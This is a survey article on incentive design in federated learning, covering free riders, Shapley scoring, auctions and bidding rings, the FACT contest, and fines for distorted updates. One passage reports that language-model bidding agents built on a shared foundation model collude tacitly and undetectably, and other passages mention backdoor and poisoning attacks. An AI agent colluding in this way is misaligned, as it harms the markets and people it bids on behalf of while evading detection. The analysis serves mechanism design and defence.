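# Incentive Design in Federated Learning When Clients Collude or the Server Is Dishonest

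## How federated training rewards clients, and whom it trusts

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it for a while on its own data and returns an update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016, and the first large uses were on phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice recognition among them. It distinguishes this "cross-device" setting, which can involve billions of devices, from a "cross-silo" setting of roughly two to a hundred organisations, such as banks that want a common fraud detector but may not share customer records.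 *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) reports that developers have more recently begun to use federated learning to train large models over networks of strangers.

A client that takes part in federated training uses electricity, bandwidth and computing time, and may have to collect and label data. It also runs some privacy risk, because updates can leak information about the data behind them, and a firm may be helping a competitor. Economists and computer scientists have therefore designed incentive mechanisms, which are rules that turn clients' reports and updates into payments, fines or access to the finished model. Most of the mathematical guarantees for these rules assume that each client decides alone and that the server applies the rules exactly as announced.

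### One round of training

Avent and colleagues break a typical training round into five steps, which the server repeats until the engineer in charge stops it.

1. The server picks some clients from those that qualify. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
2. The chosen clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update.
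4. The server collects and combines the updates, and may drop clients that take too long.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

On phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices out of a population of at least a million. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, or one to ten days.

The usual way to combine updates is Federated Averaging. Each client takes several small steps that reduce the model's error on its own examples, and the server averages the results. The server can weight clients by how much data they hold. In *FACT or Fiction* (2024), for example, Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues give each client a weight equal to its share of all the samples used. This raises a problem of trust, because the server never sees the samples and has to learn their number some other way.

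### Combining, scoring and paying

When federated training rewards clients, the server does more than average their updates. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes four linked components that combine updates, evaluate them, convert the evaluations into rewards and distribute the rewards. The last two amount to the single job of rewarding clients.

Scoring means giving each client a number, the contribution score, for how much its update or data helped the shared model. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods into three families. In the first, the server accepts the client's own report of its data or computing power. In the second, it estimates what the client added to the result, usually with the Shapley value (defined below). In the third, it measures the client's influence on the model's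 error or keeps a record of its reputation. Self-report is the simplest method and the easiest to abuse. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) argues that if pay depends on what clients declare, a self-interested client does best by declaring the most favourable figure and skipping the training.

The server can reward clients with money or with the model itself, giving better versions to clients that contributed more. It can promise a reward before training, based on the resources a client offers, or divide the proceeds afterwards.

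These jobs conflict. To protect privacy, many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The sum is enough for combining updates, but the server cannot easily tell from it which client's update was good. Avent and colleagues similarly note that privacy protections can make it harder to find the client responsible for an attack. A server that pays clients with its own money also has a conflict of interest, because it measures the contributions it pays for.

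### The free-rider problem in numbers

Why pay at all, if every client gets a better model by joining? Bornstein and colleagues answer with a simple loss that each client tries to keep small:

loss = K / (total data used in training) + c × (the client's own data)

The first term represents the model's remaining error, which shrinks as the pool of data grows. K combines technical constants such as the noise in training. The second term is the cost of the client's own data, at c per sample. A client that trains alone has only its own m samples, so its loss is K/m + cm. This loss is smallest at m = √(K/c), where one more sample would reduce the error term by as much as it adds in cost.

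One of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. Sixteen clients held 3,125 images each, and the experimenters set the cost per image at 0.0000001024 so that 3,125 would be the best amount for a client on its own. Putting both figures into the formula gives K = 1, so the error term is simply one divided by the total number of images. A client then faces these outcomes:

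| What the client does | Error term | Data cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains alone on 3,125 images | 0.000320 | 0.000320 | 0.000640 |
| Joins 15 others who give 3,125 each, and gives 3,125 | 0.000020 | 0.000320 | 0.000340 |
| Joins the same 15 others and gives nothing | 0.000021 | 0 | 0.000021 |

A client nearly halves its loss by joining honestly, and cuts it by a further factor of sixteen if it joins but contributes no data. The other clients have already supplied 46,875 images, so the last client's 3,125 would lower the error term by only 0.0000013 while adding 240 times as much to the cost term.

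The same calculation applies to the other fifteen clients, so each client's best contribution is √(K/c) minus whatever the others give, and it drops to zero once the others together supply 3,125 images. With identical clients, the total therefore settles at 3,125, for example with one client supplying all the images and the rest none. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022), proved a similar result for clients with different costs, who weigh the model's accuracy against the cost of data. Only the client with the lowest data cost contributes, and it gathers no more than it would have alone. If a task costs too much for any single client to attempt, nobody gathers anything, even if the group could easily cover the cost.

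The numbers come from a simplified model. The error term is a bound from convergence theory, all clients draw on the same kind of data, and the experimenters chose the cost instead of measuring it. The clients were processors on a computing cluster, so the experiment did not observe hospitals or phone owners deciding whether to shirk. The calculation shows what a purely self-interested client would do and how strong its incentive is.

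It also raises the question of how much data to want from clients. If all sixteen give 3,125 images, their losses add up to 0.00544. The total is the same if one client gives 3,125 and the rest give nothing, because the clients save on data exactly what they lose in error. The total is lowest when the group supplies 12,500 images, about 781 each, which leaves every client with a loss of 0.00016. Bornstein and colleagues aim for a rule that brings each client back to 3,125 images, which is more than the clients would choose as a group. Karimireddy and colleagues defend the larger target because the people who use the finished model also gain from its accuracy. They argue that maximising data probably serves society best in the long run, even where free access would be better in the short run.

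### Paying with a better or worse model

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose needs no money. The server announces in advance how accurate a model each client will get back for each amount of data:

- Up to the amount the client would have gathered alone, it receives a model no better than one trained on its own data.
- Beyond that amount, each extra sample buys slightly more accuracy than it costs the client to produce.
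- This continues until the client's reward reaches the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's data, and from there on it receives that full model.

A rational client keeps adding data until it reaches the full model. In the main example, which has at least three identical clients who could each have done the task alone, every client contributes 1.5 to 3 times as much data as it would have gathered on its own. All of them receive the best model, so the server never carries out its threat to give out a worse one.

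Under this scheme, clients end up exactly as well off as if they had trained alone, because the rule converts the whole gain from cooperation into extra data. A client therefore loses by taking part if the server delivers even slightly less than it promised. The basic version also requires the server to know each client's cost, or at least to be able to check it. For hidden costs, Karimireddy and colleagues describe a variant that gets clients to report them truthfully, but the server has to give up some of the benefit.

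### What the guarantees promise

Designers judge incentive mechanisms by a few standard properties, and the exact wording of each decides what it protects against.

A mechanism is truthful if no client can gain by misreporting its cost, data or update. Bornstein and colleagues use the strong form for reports of cost, under which a false report never lowers a client's loss, whatever the other clients do. A weaker form guarantees only that honesty is a client's best choice when everyone else is honest, which gives little assurance to a client who suspects that the others are lying. Tu and colleagues define truthfulness without specifying which form they mean. Both forms consider only one client changing its report at a time.

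A mechanism is individually rational if each client does at least as well by joining as by staying out. Tu and colleagues require only that a client not lose by taking part. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026), require that a client do at least as well as it could by training alone, which is more demanding and more realistic. In the CIFAR-10 example, that means a loss of at most 0.00064.

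Budget balance means that payments out equal payments in, so the server neither subsidises the scheme nor profits from it. Alkarmi and colleagues also define a weak version, in which the server may take in more than it pays out. Tu and colleagues use the term to mean that total payments stay within a fixed budget. These differences matter when the server may be dishonest, because a server allowed to keep a surplus has a reason to enlarge it.

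The Shapley value concerns fairness. It scores a client by the average value it adds over all the orders in which the clients could have joined. Suppose a company would value a model trained on client A's data alone at 60, one trained on client B's alone at 40, and one trained on both at 80. If A joins first it adds 60, and B then adds 20. If B joins first it adds 40, and so does A. A's average is 50 and B's is 30, and the two scores add up to the 80 that the joint model is worth. For n clients the formula is:

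φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include client i, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on that group's data. The first bracket is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the clients in S join before client i. The second is the change in value when client i joins S.

The Shapley value is popular because it is the only scoring rule that meets four conditions at once: the scores add up to the total, clients with equal effect get equal scores, a client that adds nothing gets nothing, and the scores for two separate measures of value can be added together. An exact calculation needs a value for every possible group of clients, which means more than a million values for twenty clients, so servers use estimates. These estimates carry random error, and *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation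 in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that a client can also manipulate them with poisoned data.

Fair division also does not guarantee participation. If A in the example could earn the 60 by training alone, it should leave rather than accept its Shapley share of 50. Alkarmi and colleagues found the same weakness in a full model of federated learning. When some clients' data are more useful than others', Shapley-based payments can leave a client worse off than training alone, even though its data help the rest. They also proved that such payments generally lead clients to contribute more data than is best for them as a group. The Shapley value averages over small groups, where data are scarce and each sample adds more, so it rewards clients for value they would have created in federations that do not exist.

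### Who might cheat

Selfish clients want the trained model or the payment but would rather not do the work. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya contrast them with obedient clients, who follow the protocol even to their own disadvantage, and consider such obedience unrealistic. They describe several ways of free riding, or receiving the trained model while contributing little or nothing. A client can send back the model it just received, add a little noise to make it look trained, or submit the difference between two successive shared models as its own update. Training usually still converges with free riders, but the resulting model is worse. Selfish clients can also exaggerate their capabilities in order to be selected, as *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes. Better-designed rewards do not automatically prevent misreporting, since rewarding any single quality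 can itself encourage it, according to *MURIM* (2025).

A coalition is a group of clients, possibly including the server, that coordinates its behaviour and may share the gains. It can be harmless and even sensible, as when sixteen clients agree to supply 781 images each, though each would still be tempted to break the agreement. The danger is that one member may accept a small loss from a false report because it brings another member a larger gain, and the two then share the net gain. A truthful mechanism does not protect against this, because it guarantees only that no client gains by misreporting alone. Avent and colleagues distinguish clients who coordinate within a round from those who pass what they have learned to clients in later rounds. A single party can also form a coalition by registering under several fake identities, often called Sybils, and it then keeps all the gains.

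Some malicious clients try to ruin the model's accuracy. Others plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. For example, it might classify green cars as birds. Fines work poorly on malicious clients, who may value the damage more than the money. For this reason, Bornstein and colleagues leave malicious updates out of their analysis and consider only selfish clients that all want an accurate model.

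The server can also be dishonest. Security researchers usually distinguish an honest-but-curious server, which reads everything it receives but follows the protocol, from a malicious one, which may also tamper with training. Avent and colleagues draw the line this way because their concern is privacy. When clients are paid, a server can also cheat by falsifying the scores or keeping part of the money, even if it trains the model correctly and reads nothing it shouldn't. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022) warns that an untruthful server can compromise "privacy and benefits for all clients involved".

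### How the standard assumptions read

Karimireddy and colleagues state that in their scheme "the only guarantee is that the server truthfully executes the protocol". Clients cannot renegotiate the rules and can only join or stay away. The scheme sets privacy aside, so clients send their data to the server and wait for a model in return. Their incentive is the server's promise to grade that model correctly, so the whole result depends on the server being honest.

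Bornstein and colleagues assume that the server is honest and that clients act independently. Their mechanism, FACT, pays clients according to how their reported costs compare with those of others. Its "No Collusion" assumption is that clients know nothing about one another's costs, and that each believes its own cost is equally likely to be above or below another client's. Two hospitals that compared budgets would therefore violate it even if they had no plan to collude. In discussing FACT's limits, Bornstein and colleagues leave open how to handle clients that collude, clients that are only boundedly rational (choosing by habit, imitation or rough judgement instead of full calculation), and untrustworthy servers, which they say would require new incentives or other methods.

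Tu and colleagues had already objected in 2021 that several scoring methods depended on a trusted central server to measure contributions honestly. The assumption of an honest server survives partly because it has a respectable argument behind it. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026), a study of privacy protection, assumes that clients may collude with each other but not with the server, because large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run the servers while clients may be anonymous individuals. An appendix lets the server collude too, but the colluders still follow the protocol and only pool what they see.

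Trusting the server to follow the rules is reasonable when it belongs to a phone maker with a brand to protect. It is much less reasonable when the server belongs to one of several competing firms, or to an unknown operator on an open network. Avent and colleagues suggested a middle position, a "trusted-but-verified" server that can break the rules but is very likely to be caught and to face damage to its reputation or legal action. Engineers have made progress on this for privacy. In the system behind *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a phone can check which program the server is running before it sends any data. Cheating on payments is harder to deter this way, because concern for reputation deters only cheating that someone can detect. In ordinary federated learning, a client sees its own update, the next shared model and its own reward. Without the other clients' updates,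 it cannot recompute the average or check the score that determines its payment.

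## Paying clients by the costs they report

A server that pays clients enough to cover their costs has to learn those costs from the clients, who earn more if they exaggerate. The usual answer in federated learning is an auction. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya report that the most common type is the reverse auction, in which the server is the buyer, each client bids the price at which it would train, and the lowest bids win.

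### Why a lone client bids its true cost

If the server paid each winner its own bid, every client would bid above its cost. Many auctions therefore pay winners a price that their own bids do not set. Suppose clients A, B, C and D have costs of 2, 3, 5 and 9, and the server wants two of them. It hires the two lowest bidders and pays each the lowest losing bid. If all four bid honestly, it hires A and B at 5 each, so A makes a profit of 3 and B makes a profit of 2.

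No client can gain by lying on its own. A wins with any bid below 5 and still receives 5, while a bid above 5 loses it the job. C could win by bidding below B's 3, but the price would be 3, and C would lose 2 on the work.

This is a simple case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. The server chooses the clients who can do the job at the lowest total reported cost, and pays each winner the amount by which its presence lowers the total reported cost of the other clients hired. Without A, the server would hire B and C at a total cost of 8. With A, it needs only B besides A, at a cost of 3, so A receives 8 − 3 = 5, as before.

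The VCG rule can also handle harder problems than equal jobs at different costs. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (Zhang, Wei and Berry, 2021) ignores the cost of training and considers clients who want the shared model to suit their own data. Such a client might tamper with its updates to shift the model in its favour, especially if its data are unusual and plentiful. Payments modelled on VCG remove this incentive, but calculating them exactly requires solving the training problem once with all clients and once more for each client, with that client left out. The paper approximates the payments to avoid most of that work. It assumes a trusted server, and its guarantee covers a single client that departs from the protocol.

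### Bidding rings

If C instead bids 8.99, A and B still win, but the price rises from 5 to 8.99. C earns nothing either way, so it loses nothing by lying, and A can pay C part of its extra 3.99. Two winners can also collude. If B bids 8.99, it loses its place to C, but A's profit rises by more than B gives up.

| Bids | Clients hired | Server pays | True cost of the work | Profit of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
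| All honest | A and B | 10.00 | 5 | 3.00, 2.00, 0 |
| C bids 8.99 | A and B | 17.98 | 5 | 6.99, 5.99, 0 |
| B bids 8.99 | A and C | 17.98 | 7 | 6.99, 0, 3.99 |

In the last row, A and B together earn 6.99 instead of 5, and the server ends up with a more expensive worker. C, which is not in the ring, also gains a lot.

In *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025) proved similar results for ordinary auctions, in which bidders buy identical items. Under VCG, colluding buyers bid too low, never win more items than they would honestly, and leave outsiders no worse off. Their collusion never raises the seller's revenue or the total value created. If bidders' valuations are independent draws from one distribution, adding as many independent bidders as there are colluders brings expected total value back at least to the level of an honest auction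 without the new bidders. This result is much more useful to a server choosing among thousands of phones than to one choosing among a handful of hospitals.

A fixed price does not solve the problem either. Kudva and colleagues showed that when the number of items is limited, colluders can overbid to win more of them and then redistribute them among themselves. Similarly, in federated learning, D could accept a fixed payment of 6, below its cost of 9, to win one of the limited places and let A do the training.

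### What the guarantees in federated auctions cover

Federated auctions guarantee only that a client cannot gain by lying alone. *FL-Market* (2021), an auction for updates to which clients add noise for privacy, defines a truthful auction as one in which no bidder gains from a false bid while the other bids stay fixed. The proof in *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025) compares one client's benefit from a true bid with its benefit from a false one. *Toward an Automated Auction Framework for Wireless Federated Learning Services Market* (2019) extends the guarantee to false statements of data size, but not to joint lies. *Auction-Based Ex-Post-Payment Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning* (2022) assumes that clients are "independent and non-colluding".

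In *Privacy as Commodity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) propose an auction in which clients sell privacy. Each client reports how much it values its privacy, and the server pays it to add less of the noise that protects its update. The auction aims for the strong form of truthfulness, but the neural network that sets the payments achieves this only approximately. Sun and colleagues assume that clients do not collude. They note that a subset could coordinate bids to inflate payments, and leave the problem to future work.

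*Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists collusion resistance as a desirable property and defines it as the absence of any subgroup that can profit from colluding. The only method it describes as guarding against collusion sets a minimum bid for servers competing for clients, since the servers might all agree to bid very little. This protects clients from colluding servers but does not address collusion among clients.

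### Auctions that try to resist rings

Kudva and colleagues describe two stronger guarantees from auction theory. An auction is t-truthful if no coalition of up to t members can profit, even when members pay one another. It is group-strategyproof if no coalition can make one member better off without making another worse off. In the example above, group-strategyproofness would rule out the ring of A and C, because A gains and C loses nothing. It would not rule out the ring of A and B, because B gives up its profit of 2, although A could easily compensate B.

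*Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015), a study of procurement in general, proposes that bidders declare their rings along with their costs. The auction is truthful for a whole coalition, provided that the members know one another's costs and divide their gains efficiently. This might be expensive, as the example shows. Suppose the server applies the VCG rule to A and C as if they were one bidder. Without the ring, the server would have to hire B and D for 12. With it, the only other cost is B's 3, so the server pays the ring 12 − 3 = 9. The ring has no reason to lie, because the server already pays it what it could have obtained by lying. If all four clients declared a single ring, the server would have no outside bid from which to set a price.

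Kudva and colleagues try to identify the colluders instead. A classifier, perhaps trained on earlier auctions, labels each bidder as colluding or independent. The seller then sets one price using only the bids of those labelled independent, and no winner's own bid affects that price. Bidders labelled independent get to buy first, and suspected colluders can buy whatever is left at the same price. If every label is right, even a coalition gains nothing by lying. If some are wrong, bidders who really are independent still gain nothing by lying. Kudva and colleagues found that labelling an independent bidder as a colluder does more harm than missing a colluder, so the classifier should favour the independent label when the evidence is unclear.

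Collusion may be getting harder to detect. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) considers firms whose bidding agents run on the same foundation model. The agents never communicate, and each one's bids look competitive on their own, but the bids move together in a way that causes harm. A test that compares one agent's bids with a competitive benchmark cannot detect this, however much data it uses. The study demonstrates the effect in language-model agents and reports that bids in a working market, the auctions for assembling Ethereum blocks, are already dependent enough for it to matter. Federated clients that bid through similar software could collude in the same way without any agreement, and a classifier that examines one client at a time would miss it.

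Two federated schemes claim some protection against coalitions, but neither proves that a bidding ring cannot profit. In *FedMark-FM*, Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen (2026) designed a market for material used to adapt large models, such as document collections and small add-on models. The market lowers payments to sellers who inflate their costs, submit copies or split themselves into several identities. The threat model includes collusion between clients, which audits and caps on groups are meant to handle. The stress tests cover false identities, duplicates and individual cost inflation, among other attacks, but not bidding rings.

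*Collusion-Resistant and Reliable Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2025) addresses a different coalition, between a dishonest server and a friendly client. The server designs easy tasks around the client's data, so that the client builds up an undeserved reputation and wins better-paid work elsewhere. The scheme compares the ratings that different servers give the same client and lowers the standing of a server whose ratings differ greatly from the others. It relies on a trusted authority to keep the records, and it would not detect clients agreeing on their prices.

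### How FACT replaces the auction with a contest

An auction turns away willing clients and usually needs money from the server. FACT, which Bornstein and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, admits every client and pays its rewards out of the clients' own payments. It aims to have each client use √(K/c) samples, the number that client would use if it trained alone. As in the free-rider calculation, c is the client's cost per sample and the model's error is K divided by the total amount of data.

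Each client reports a cost r, which may differ from its true cost c. The server concludes that it should contribute m_r = √(K/r) samples. If the client actually contributes m, and the others contribute S in total, it owes a penalty:

penalty = λ × (g/(2λ) + m_r − m)², where g = r − K/(m_r + S)²

Here g is what an honest client would save on balance by leaving out one sample, avoiding the cost r but losing a little accuracy. The server chooses λ, which sets how harsh the penalty is. Near m_r, each sample left out raises the penalty by about g, which cancels the saving and makes m_r the client's best choice.

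Even a client that contributes exactly m_r incurs a penalty of g²/(4λ). The server sets λ so that this penalty takes a fixed share of what the client gains by joining, and the client keeps a share α/2, where α lies between 0 and 2. In the CIFAR-10 example, joining with 3,125 images lowers the loss from 0.00064 to 0.00034, a gain of 0.0003. With α = 1, the penalty takes half of that gain, 0.00015.

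The penalty works if clients report honestly. A client that reports four times its true cost halves the contribution that the server expects, and so escapes the punishment for giving less. FACT therefore adds a fee, which each client pays before training:

fee = K/m − K/(m + S) − penalty

The penalty and the fee add up to K/m − K/(m + S), the client's whole benefit from the others' data. After paying both, the client has a loss of K/m + cm, the same as if it trained alone.

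The contest returns the fees to clients as prizes. After training, the server randomly divides the reported costs into groups of three, and the client with the middle report in each group wins. Its prize is 3/n times the sum of all the other clients' fees, where n is the number of clients. This is roughly three times the average fee, because only one client in three wins. With 16 clients and α = 1, the prize on CIFAR-10 is about 0.00042. A winner's final loss is 0.00022, a loser's is 0.00064, and the average is about 0.0005.

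To win, a client needs one rival whose cost is below its report and one whose cost is above it. If F is the share of clients with costs below its report, the probability of this is 2F(1 − F), since either rival can be the one with the lower cost. The probability is highest, at one half, when F = 1/2 and the report is the median. Under FACT's no-collusion assumption, each client believes its own cost is the median, so reporting it is the best strategy.

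### What the experiments tested

Bornstein and colleagues repeated the 16-client CIFAR-10 experiment with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving each client 3,750 images. In some runs every client had the same mix of images, and in others the mix varied. On CIFAR-10, clients in FACT ended with up to three times less loss than they would have had alone, and on MNIST up to four times less. In a third experiment, which divided skin-cancer images among 10 clients that stood in for hospitals, FACT reduced the loss by about 66%. In all of these tests, clients gained most by reporting their true cost.

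The experimenters trained real models but simulated the contest. For each client, they drew 2,000 rival costs from a normal distribution centred on that client's true cost, with a standard deviation of 10% of that cost, and ran 100,000 trials. Every client is therefore the median by construction. An honest client wins half the time. Under the formula, its chance of winning falls to about 27% if it overstates its cost by 10%, and to about 4% if it overstates it by 20%. The result confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether real clients would believe that they are the median.

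The simulation also makes the savings look larger than they would be in a real contest, where only one client in three can win. If all 16 clients won half the time, the prizes would cost about 40% more than the fees bring in.

### Where the proof gives way

Under FACT, reporting its true cost is not always a client's best choice, although Bornstein and colleagues claim that it is, whatever the other clients do. For example, a client whose true cost is 2 and whose two rivals report 4 and 6 loses if it reports 2 but wins if it reports 5. The proof holds only for a client with the belief described above.

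The prize does not depend on the client's true cost. The contest rewards whoever best guesses the median report, and a client's true cost is its best guess only if it knows nothing else. Real clients usually know more than that. In the skin-cancer scenario, for example, one hospital is smaller than the others and finds it harder to collect data. If it knows this, it should expect its cost to be above the median and report a lower one.

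Clients that report honestly win one contest in three on average. A client that knows the true median and reports it instead wins half the time, as long as the others are honest. The temptation to misreport is greatest for clients with unusual costs. An honest client whose cost is higher than 90% of the others' wins only 18% of the time.

Partners can do better still if two of them land in the same group. If they report costs just below and just above the median, the third client wins only if its cost falls in the narrow gap between them. One of the partners therefore wins almost every time, compared with two thirds of the time for two honest members of a group. The partners don't need to know the median here. Any two nearly identical reports will work, because the third client's cost will almost always be above or below both, which leaves one partner in the middle. If the reports are exactly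 equal, the server breaks the tie between the partners at random.

With 15 clients, random grouping puts two partners in the same group only one time in seven. But if they also know the median, being separated does not hurt them, because each then wins half the time. By sharing what they know about costs, they can expect one prize between them in either case, while two honest clients would on average expect two thirds of a prize.

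If every client reports the median, all the groups are tied, each client wins a third of the time, and nobody gains over honest reporting on average. The reports then carry no information about costs. This arrangement is stable because a client that reports anything else cannot be in the middle when its two rivals have both reported the median. The same is true of any other number the clients settle on, however far it is from their real costs.

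### Do false costs reduce the data?

The appendix to FACT gives a reassuring answer for a single client. The penalty cancels when the fee is added, and the client's expected loss becomes

K/m + cm − 2F(1 − F) × (3/n) × (the other clients' fees)

A client's reported cost affects only the last term, through F, and its own data affect only the first two. So whatever cost it reports, its best contribution is √(K/c), where c is its true cost. False reports move the prizes from honest clients to better-informed ones, but do not by themselves reduce how much data anyone contributes. A false report can also slightly change the size of other clients' prizes, because it changes how a client's payment is split between penalty and fee, and only fees count towards prizes.

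This also shows that the fee, rather than the contest, makes clients contribute, because it charges each of them for the benefit of the others' data. The server could calculate the combined charge, K/m − K/(m + S), without asking clients about their costs, and return the money by a plain lottery. Contributions would stay the same, and clients would have no cost report to manipulate.

The charge does depend on m, the amount of data a client uses, which the FACT algorithm takes as given. If a client convinces the server that it used 3,125 images when it used none, it still pays 0.0003 but saves the 0.00032 that the data would have cost, so its loss before any prize falls from 0.00064 to about 0.00032. Truthful cost reports therefore protect the scheme only if the server has another way to check how much data each client used.

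A ring of all the clients could reduce contributions even with honest data counts, because most of the fees would come back to its members as prizes. Suppose the 16 CIFAR-10 clients all report sixteen times their true cost, so the server expects 781 images from each instead of 3,125. If α is close to 2, which makes the penalties small, and one client in three wins, the clients' average loss falls from about 0.00036 to 0.00024, while the total data fall from 50,000 images to 12,500. The ring would have to share its prizes and enforce the agreement, since each member on its own would do better by returning to 3,125 images.

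Later work does not appear to have closed these gaps. The 2026 privacy auction still assumes that clients do not collude. *MURIM*, which includes FACT in its comparison of earlier mechanisms, instead checks clients' statements against their behaviour. A client reports its computing power, the server calculates how long training should take, and a client that takes much longer loses reputation and pay.

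In tests with 100 clients, 10 of which lied, this check removed every liar and no honest clients when all clients had similar data. When their data differed, the loosest setting that caught every liar also removed about four or five honest clients. The check can catch a client that claims more power than it has, but a client can look more expensive than it is by claiming less power and training slowly enough to match. Several clients can do this together.

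## Fining clients whose updates differ from the rest

A client that distorts its update changes the model that everybody else receives, whereas misstating its costs changes how much money it receives. It can profit from a distorted update even if the server pays nothing for updates, since it may want to harm competitors who use the same model or to pull the model towards its own data. Some clients also send false updates to raise a contribution score. One remedy is to compare each update with the others and fine the clients whose updates stand out.

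### Why a client would distort its update

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, consider firms that train together but compete for the same customers. Each client's reward is

reward = (average squared error of the other clients) − λ × (its own squared error)

where λ is the weight it puts on its own accuracy. In the simplest version, the clients estimate an unknown average. Each sends the mean of its own samples, and the server returns the mean of all the reports. A client can add random noise or a fixed shift to its report. Because it knows what it added, it can subtract the distortion from the server's answer, and its rivals can't.

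Dorner and colleagues proved that this game has no equilibrium with limited distortion. In an equilibrium, no client gains by changing only its own behaviour, but here a client gains by distorting its report a little more as long as its rivals give the shared estimate any weight. If the noise clients can add is capped, they all add the maximum.

A client can gain by distorting its updates even when the clients aren't rivals. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four clients who train a model with a single parameter x. Clients 1 to 4 prefer x to be 0, 1, 2 and 0.5 respectively, and client 3's loss grows three times as fast as the others' as x moves away from its preferred value. Honest training settles at x = 1.25. If client 1 triples every update it sends, training settles at 0.94, which lowers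 client 1's loss from 1.56 to 0.88 and raises client 3's from 3.69 to 5.39.

### A fine on distance from the mean

To deter competitors from sabotage, Dorner and colleagues charge each client

fine = C × ‖its update − the mean of all updates‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and C sets how harsh the fine is. The server then splits each client's fine equally among the others, so the scheme is budget balanced.

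Suppose there are ten clients, and one adds noise with an average squared size of 1. The noise enters the shared estimate with a weight of one tenth, so each rival's squared error rises by 0.01, and the client's reward rises by the same amount. Its own fine rises by 0.81C, because its report moves away from the mean by nine tenths of the noise. It gets back 0.01C from the higher fines on the other clients. Its net fine therefore rises by 0.80C, which exceeds the 0.01 gain if C is above 0.0125, so the client does better by reporting honestly. For N clients the threshold is 1/((N − 1)² − 1).

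This is only the weaker form of truthfulness, and Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest equilibria also exist. They think clients are unlikely to settle on one, because honesty is the obvious thing to coordinate on and gives a higher total reward. When everyone is honest, each client expects to pay nothing on balance, and a client in a group of ten does better by joining than by working alone if λ is above 0.12.

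The server can also punish without money, by adding noise to the estimate it returns to a client whose report is far from the mean. Dorner and colleagues found a mistake in their theorem about this penalty while using a language model to formalise their results in Lean, a proof checker. A client that relies entirely on its own data ignores the server's estimate, so the noise doesn't hurt it and it can distort its reports without limit. The corrected theorem assumes that every client gives the shared estimate at least a little weight.

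Real training takes many rounds. In each round of stochastic gradient descent, clients send estimates of the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and the server averages them and moves the model a small step the opposite way. Dorner and colleagues add up the same fine over all rounds. For models whose error has a single, well-curved minimum, they proved that a rational client would add noise of at most a constant divided by C, whatever the other clients do. If C is large enough, the model learns about as fast as it would from honest clients. The theorem covers only random noise that each client draws independently, in amounts it fixes before training, so it does not cover a group that adds the same noise.

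They tested the scheme on FeMNIST, a collection of characters handwritten by about 3,600 people, and on tweets labelled by sentiment. Each writer was a client, and three clients took part in each of 10,650 rounds. A third of the writers added noise, and their simulated reward was the damage to the final model minus their fines. On FeMNIST, heavy noise raised the model's loss on test data by 0.042, and a C of 0.00005 was enough to make that unprofitable. At four times that C, 90% of honest writers were fined less than 0.006 in total over training. The tweets needed harsher fines, and at the harshest level 90% of honest writers were fined less than 0.034 in total, compared with damage of 0.079 from noise. The noisy writers did not coordinate, so the experiments did not test a coalition.

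### A fine on the size of the update

Chakarov and colleagues are concerned with clients that exaggerate, as client 1 did. Their rule ignores the mean and charges for length:

payment = C × (‖its update‖² − the average of ‖update‖² over the other clients)

If one client's update has a squared length of 9 and two others have 4 each, the first pays 5C and the others receive 2.5C each, so this rule is budget balanced too.

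For any tolerance ε, the server can choose C so that a client's best update is within about ε of its true one and the client gains at most an amount proportional to ε by lying. Both results assume that everyone else is honest. They cover clients that scale up their updates, add noise, react to earlier rounds or change an update's direction within limits.

They do not cover clients that scale their updates down. Under the formula, an empty update has a length of zero, so the other clients pay whoever sends it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, concede a similar weakness in their own scheme, which has no server. Neighbouring clients compare how abruptly their models change, and the one with the larger change pays the other, so a saboteur that always sends tiny gradients may collect money. Chen and Wang argue that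 a selfish client wouldn't do this, because its data would then have less influence on the model. They also point out that the total gain from cheating stays finite in their scheme, whereas in both earlier schemes it can grow without limit as training continues.

Chakarov and colleagues also give an upper bound on what a nearly honest client pays. The bound depends on ζ², the most by which the squared length of a client's true gradient can differ from that of the average gradient, and on ρ², the largest difference in how noisy clients' gradients are. If both stay fixed, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of clients, N, grows. Even if ζ and ρ grow as fast as the fourth root of N, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

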